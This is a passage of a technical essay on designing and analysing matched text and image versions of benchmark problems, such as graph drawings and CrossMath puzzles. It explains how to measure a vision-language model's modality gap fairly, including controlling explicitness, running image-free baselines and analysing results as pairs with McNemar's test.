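The error grows when a reader has to combine several values. Between the first two breakpoints, the line falls by about 200 over a distance of 11. If the plot is 400 pixels tall and covers a range of 200, the same reader knows each height to within 1, so the fall is between 198 and 202. The distance is between 10.8 and 11.2, so the slope could be anything from about −17.7 to −18.7. The formula gives −18.18, but a matched text would give −18.

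Rounding can change the answer to a question, so researchers should recompute every answer using values from across the range of possible readings and drop any problem whose answer changes. Alternatively, they could leave the text exact and print the values beside the points in the plot. The reader would then not need the axes, which is acceptable in a test of reasoning but not in a test of plot reading.

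The value of *p* should come from people or a measuring program. If it came from the model under test, a model with poor vision would get a vaguer text, and the gap between its text and image scores would understate that weakness. *W* should be the width of the saved image, not of any smaller copy that the model's software makes.

### 4. Match the explicitness

Researchers can separate the difference in explicitness between the matrix and the drawing from the difference between text and images by adding two more versions:

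| | Connections to be worked out | Connections stated |
|---|---|---|
| Text | List of strokes with coordinates | Matrix as text |
| Image | Drawing | Picture of the matrix |

The picture of the matrix is rendered text. The list of strokes describes what is on the page without stating what connects to what. With the five nodes at the corners of a pentagon, in an image 400 pixels square, part of the list might read

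```
circle     centre (200, 50)   radius 20
circle     centre (343, 154)  radius 20
circle     centre (288, 321)  radius 20
line       (216, 62)   (327, 142)
line       (282, 302)  (206, 69)
arrowhead  tip (327, 142)
arrowhead  tip (282, 302)
text "0"   (200, 50)
text "1"   (343, 154)
text "2"   (288, 321)
text "7"   (279, 92)
text "4"   (255, 182)
```

The first line runs from near (200, 50) to near (343, 154), and its arrowhead is at the second end, so it is an edge from node 0 to node 1. The "7" near its middle is its capacity.

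The lines should stop at the edges of the circles, as they do in the drawing. If they ran to the centres, a reader could match identical coordinates without judging distances. The full list should also be in random order, so that an entry's position reveals nothing. A simple program would need the 200 comparisons counted earlier, whether it started from this list or from strokes it had already found in the drawing.

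Suppose two models get these scores, in percent:

| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix as text | 90 | 90 |
| Picture of the matrix | 84 | 55 |
| List of strokes | 62 | 85 |
| Drawing | 48 | 48 |

The usual comparison of the matrix with the drawing gives a gap of 42 points for both models, but for different reasons. Model A mostly has trouble working out connections, whether in text or images. Its score drops 6 points from text to image when the connections are stated and 14 when they aren't, an average of 10. When it has to work out the connections, its score drops 28 points in text and 36 in images, an average of 32. Model B mostly has trouble with images, which lower its score by an average of 36 points. Having to work out the connections lowers it by an average of only 6.

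In each case, the two averages add up to 42. This is true for any scores. If *T* and *I* stand for text and image accuracy, with the subscript *s* for stated connections and *w* for connections to be worked out, then

$$T_s - I_w = \frac{(T_s - I_s) + (T_w - I_w)}{2} + \frac{(T_s - T_w) + (I_s - I_w)}{2}$$

The first fraction is the average effect of the medium and the second is the average effect of explicitness. Researchers should also report the four differences, because the averages can hide how those differences vary. Model A's score drops 8 points more from text to image when the connections have to be worked out than when they are explicit. Those 8 points are the best evidence in the table that the model has particular difficulty tracing drawn lines.

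### Is a list of strokes a reasonable text?

One can object that nobody describes a graph by listing strokes, and that people would find such a list very hard to use. A model could score badly on it because the format is unfamiliar or because it makes mistakes with coordinates, and the drawing would then look better by comparison than it should. If model A had scored 45% on the stroke list instead of 62%, the image would seem to help by 3 points when the model has to work out the connections.

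Using a standard drawing format makes the text less unusual. Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), which browsers use to display drawings, is code that specifies lines, circles and other shapes by their coordinates. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Scalable Vector Graphics-Driven Image Understanding* (2023) converted images into SVG so that models without vision could answer questions about them. *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (2024) tested models on the meaning of pictures, giving them only the SVG or computer-aided design code.

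*Visually Descriptive Language Model for Vector Graphics Reasoning* (2024) compared the two media more directly. The researchers used VTracer, a program that converts pixels into shapes by fixed rules, and trained the language model inside LLaVA-1.5 on the resulting SVG code. It consistently did better than the whole LLaVA model trained on the images. So a language model can learn to use coordinates, at least for simple drawings. The researchers note that SVG represents photographs and three-dimensional scenes inefficiently.

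SVG code can also contain hidden preprocessing. Graphviz, a common graph-drawing program, writes the names of the two connected nodes into the code for each edge, so anyone who uses its files has to remove those names first. VTracer can't add them because it works only from the pixels.

Researchers can check whether the stroke list's format is the obstacle by asking the model easy questions about the list, such as which circle is nearest to a given point. If the model fails these, its score on the list can't serve as a control for the drawing. Passing answers only part of the objection, because a person follows a line at a glance but needs several minutes to compare coordinates. The drawing and the list involve equal work only for a reader such as the simple program. The design keeps the content and the number of comparisons the same, but it can't make the two versions equally natural.

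### 5. Keep the instructions the same

Different instructions can produce a gap by themselves, since changing the form of a request can affect how much working a model writes out. *MoGround* (2026) uses one set of instructions for questions with an image, a caption or both. The instructions cover each case and tell the model to guess if it can't determine the answer, which also prevents it from refusing more often when it has no image.

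For some pairs, it is difficult to use identical instructions in both versions. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, the maximum-flow instructions name the source and sink, and the image version also gives the colours of those two circles. If every circle had its number printed inside, the same sentence would work for both versions.

The answer format, the request for working and the length limit should also be the same in both versions. Xu and colleagues used the same step-by-step prompt for every version of a CrossMath puzzle.

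### 6. Recover the structure from each version

In a round-trip test, a program or person receives only one version and tries to rebuild the original data. For the matrix, this takes a few lines of code. For the drawing, people or a specialised recognition program would write down the edges, directions and capacities. Comparing the two versions side by side is a weaker check, because a person might use the matrix to decide whether a blurred digit in the drawing is a 1 or a 7.

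A graph should pass only if the reader recovers all of it. If readers get each edge right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will fully recover only about 60% of ten-edge graphs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Checking a sample leaves some uncertainty. If readers recover all 100 graphs in a random sample, up to about 3% of the whole set could still be unreadable, at the usual 95% level of confidence, and that could account for up to about 3 points of the gap. Xu and colleagues avoided sampling by having people verify that the two versions matched for all 250 CrossMath test puzzles.

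*VCode* (2025) uses a different kind of round trip to test models. One model converts an image to SVG code, and a second model answers questions about the picture rendered from that code. Models did worse on these pictures than on the originals. People did too, so the conversion had probably lost or distorted some of the content.

A round-trip test can also show that material made for people doesn't suit models. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) used pictures in which a speech bubble marked the speaker and a dashed line showed where someone was looking. Models struggled to identify these elements, so the researchers made a version for models with most of the information in text. The models identified everything in it reliably, but they were no longer taking the same test as people.

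### Testing people on both versions

Recovering the structure doesn't show how hard the problem is to solve from each version. Researchers can test this by having people solve both versions. In *CREATE* (2026), people solved 22.8% of word-association puzzles from photographs, and models solved 53% when they received the same words as text. We can't use these figures to compare people's vision with the models' vision unless people also try the text version.

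Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave 11 people text and image versions of a memory test. They had to find tokens hidden in boxes, opening one box at a time and avoiding any they had already ruled out. When people could see their previous moves, as the models always could, they averaged 0.970 out of 1 on the harder level with text and 0.957 with images. GPT-5 scored 0.631 in one setting with images alone and 0.989 when it also received text.

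Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the models, not the task. The result supports this, but people's scores were so close to the maximum that a difference in difficulty might not have shown. When people couldn't see their previous moves, they scored 0.838 from text and 0.891 from images, so the image version may have been slightly easier for them. The two versions also required answers in different formats, a box number for text and a pair of coordinates for images.

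Haznitrama and colleagues found no significant effect of medium on people's scores in this test, but with 11 people, that isn't strong evidence that the versions are equally hard. It would be better to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 3 points, and test enough people to rule out a difference that large.

They also cite a third test, in which people averaged 43% to 44% on text puzzles and 81% on image puzzles. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the medium, because the text puzzles use patterns of characters and the image puzzles use different patterns of shapes.

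### 7. Test without the image

Problems that a model can solve from the question alone shrink the measured gap. If they make up 30% of the set and the gap on the rest is 20 points, the measured gap will be 14 points. *Puzzling-Bench* found that models still solved 28% to 32% of its puzzles without the images. Memorizing published answers doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT-6.1 Sol did no worse on puzzles from after its training cutoff than on much older ones.

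A second baseline adds a blank image of the usual size, so that the input still contains an image. Chow and colleagues included a white image whenever they gave a model only the caption. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) uses a black image and counts how often a model is right with the real image and wrong with the black one. A model that ignored the image and guessed among four options would do this 3/16 of the time, or almost 19%. Subtracting the cases where the model was right with the black image and wrong with the real one would remove the effect of guessing.

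Researchers can also remove the problems that a model solves without the image and rescore the rest, as *X-Reasoner* (2025) does. But on four-option questions, about a quarter of guesses will be right, so filtering on a single run would remove many problems that do need the image. It is safer to remove only problems that models solve without the image in several runs.

### 8. Vary the text and the drawing

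Even a matched pair uses only one of many possible text encodings and one of many possible drawings. *When Vision Meets Graphs* (2026), a survey, notes that a model reading the text is not guaranteed to give the same answer if the nodes are renumbered or the edges reordered. In *Graph Drawing for LLMs* (2025), straight-line drawings gave better results on more complex questions about a graph's overall structure. The researchers suggest that the layout method for these drawings highlights symmetries and tightly connected groups.

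The alternatives should be equally explicit and precise, or the problems from steps 3 and 4 will return. Suppose a model scores 90%, 82% and 76% from three texts that all state the connections, and 60%, 55% and 48% from three drawings. The average gap is about 28 points, but it ranges from 16, between the lowest text and the highest drawing, to 42, between the highest text and the lowest drawing. Reporting all three figures is more informative than reporting only the average, and it avoids the temptation to pick one.

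### 9. Analyse the pairs

Because a model answers the same problem twice, researchers should analyse the results as pairs. Let *b* and *c* now be the numbers, rather than the shares, of problems that the model solves only from text and only from images. If neither version has an advantage, a problem solved in just one version is equally likely to fall into either group. McNemar's test measures how far the results are from an even split:

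$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

When *b* + *c* is reasonably large, this value exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time by chance.

Take the invented model that scored 80% from text and 62% from images on 200 problems. If it solved 42 problems only from text and 6 only from images, the statistic is 36²/48, or 27.0. If the numbers were 60 and 24, it is 36²/84, or about 15.4. Both are far above 3.84. The uncertainty in the gap is larger in the second case, because more problems went each way. The approximate 95% range is 18 ± 6.3 points in the first case and 18 ± 8.6 in the second, using the formula

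$$\text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

and taking 1.96 standard errors on each side.

Pairing matters more when the gap is small. Suppose the model solved 160 of 200 problems from text and 152 from images, a gap of 4 points. If these scores came from two separate sets of problems, the difference could easily be chance. But suppose the problems were paired, and the model solved 10 only from text and 2 only from images. Twelve tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 3.9% of the time. If the model had instead solved 30 only from text and 22 only from images, McNemar's statistic would be only 1.2, and the same 4-point gap would be weak evidence of any difference.

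McNemar's test assumes each problem counts once. CrossMath's 1,000 test images show 250 puzzles, each in four styles. If a model gives the same answers whatever the style, treating the images as 1,000 separate problems makes the margin of error half as wide as it should be. One solution is to average the results for each puzzle, then repeatedly draw random samples of whole puzzles to see how much the overall gap varies. *CulturalCrosswords* (2026) uses this kind of resampling to check its comparisons.

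The same method works for the two-by-two design in step 4, but that design needs more problems. With 200 problems and independent errors, the standard error for model A's 8-point contrast would be about 6 points, so the contrast could well be due to chance. With 1,000 problems, the standard error would be about 2.7 points.

### CrossMath as an equivalent pair

CrossMath follows much of this procedure. Each puzzle has a unique answer, people checked every pair, the prompt stays the same, and the images come in four styles. Both versions show numbers and operators in a grid without listing the equations, so hidden preprocessing probably explains little of the gap. The image may even be easier in one respect, since a reader of the text table has to count columns to follow a vertical equation.

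The gap is nevertheless very large. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus solved 92.8% of the puzzles completely from text, 12.4% from images and 74.8% when given both. It got 97.3% of the individual numbers right from text and 35.7% from images. Some of the gap may come from misplaced answers. The model has to list the missing numbers in order, so if it overlooks one blank, all the later numbers move up a place and will usually count as wrong.

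Xu and colleagues argue that perception isn't the models' main problem. They report that models made few errors when copying the puzzles into tables, and that accuracy fell as missing numbers took more steps to find. For Qwen3.5-27B, it fell from 42.3% for one step to 5.9% for four or more. They argue that misreading would affect every number equally.

This second argument is wrong, because a longer chain of equations also requires more reading. Finding a number in one step requires reading two given numbers and an operator (three cells), while a chain of four steps requires at least five given numbers and four operators (nine cells). Suppose a model makes no arithmetic mistakes but reads each cell correctly only 75% of the time. It would find about 42% of the one-step numbers and 7.5% of the four-step numbers, which is close to the actual results. Poor reading alone could therefore produce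 the decline that Xu and colleagues attribute to reasoning.

The low copying errors are better evidence for their view, although a model may read a puzzle less carefully when solving it than when copying it. Their training results are less clear. After training on 5,000 puzzles in image form, Qwen3.5-9B solved 50.4% of the test puzzles from images, up from 3.2%. Its text score also rose, from 44.0% to 76.4%, so much of the improvement on images seems to have come from getting better at the puzzles in general. The gap between the text and image scores narrowed from 40.8 to 26.0 points.

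According to the *CrossMath* repository (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation program saves several answers to each puzzle. If the models wrote out the equations they used, researchers could compare these with the original grids and count how often a wrong answer began with a misread cell. This count could help show how much of the remaining gap comes from misreading.
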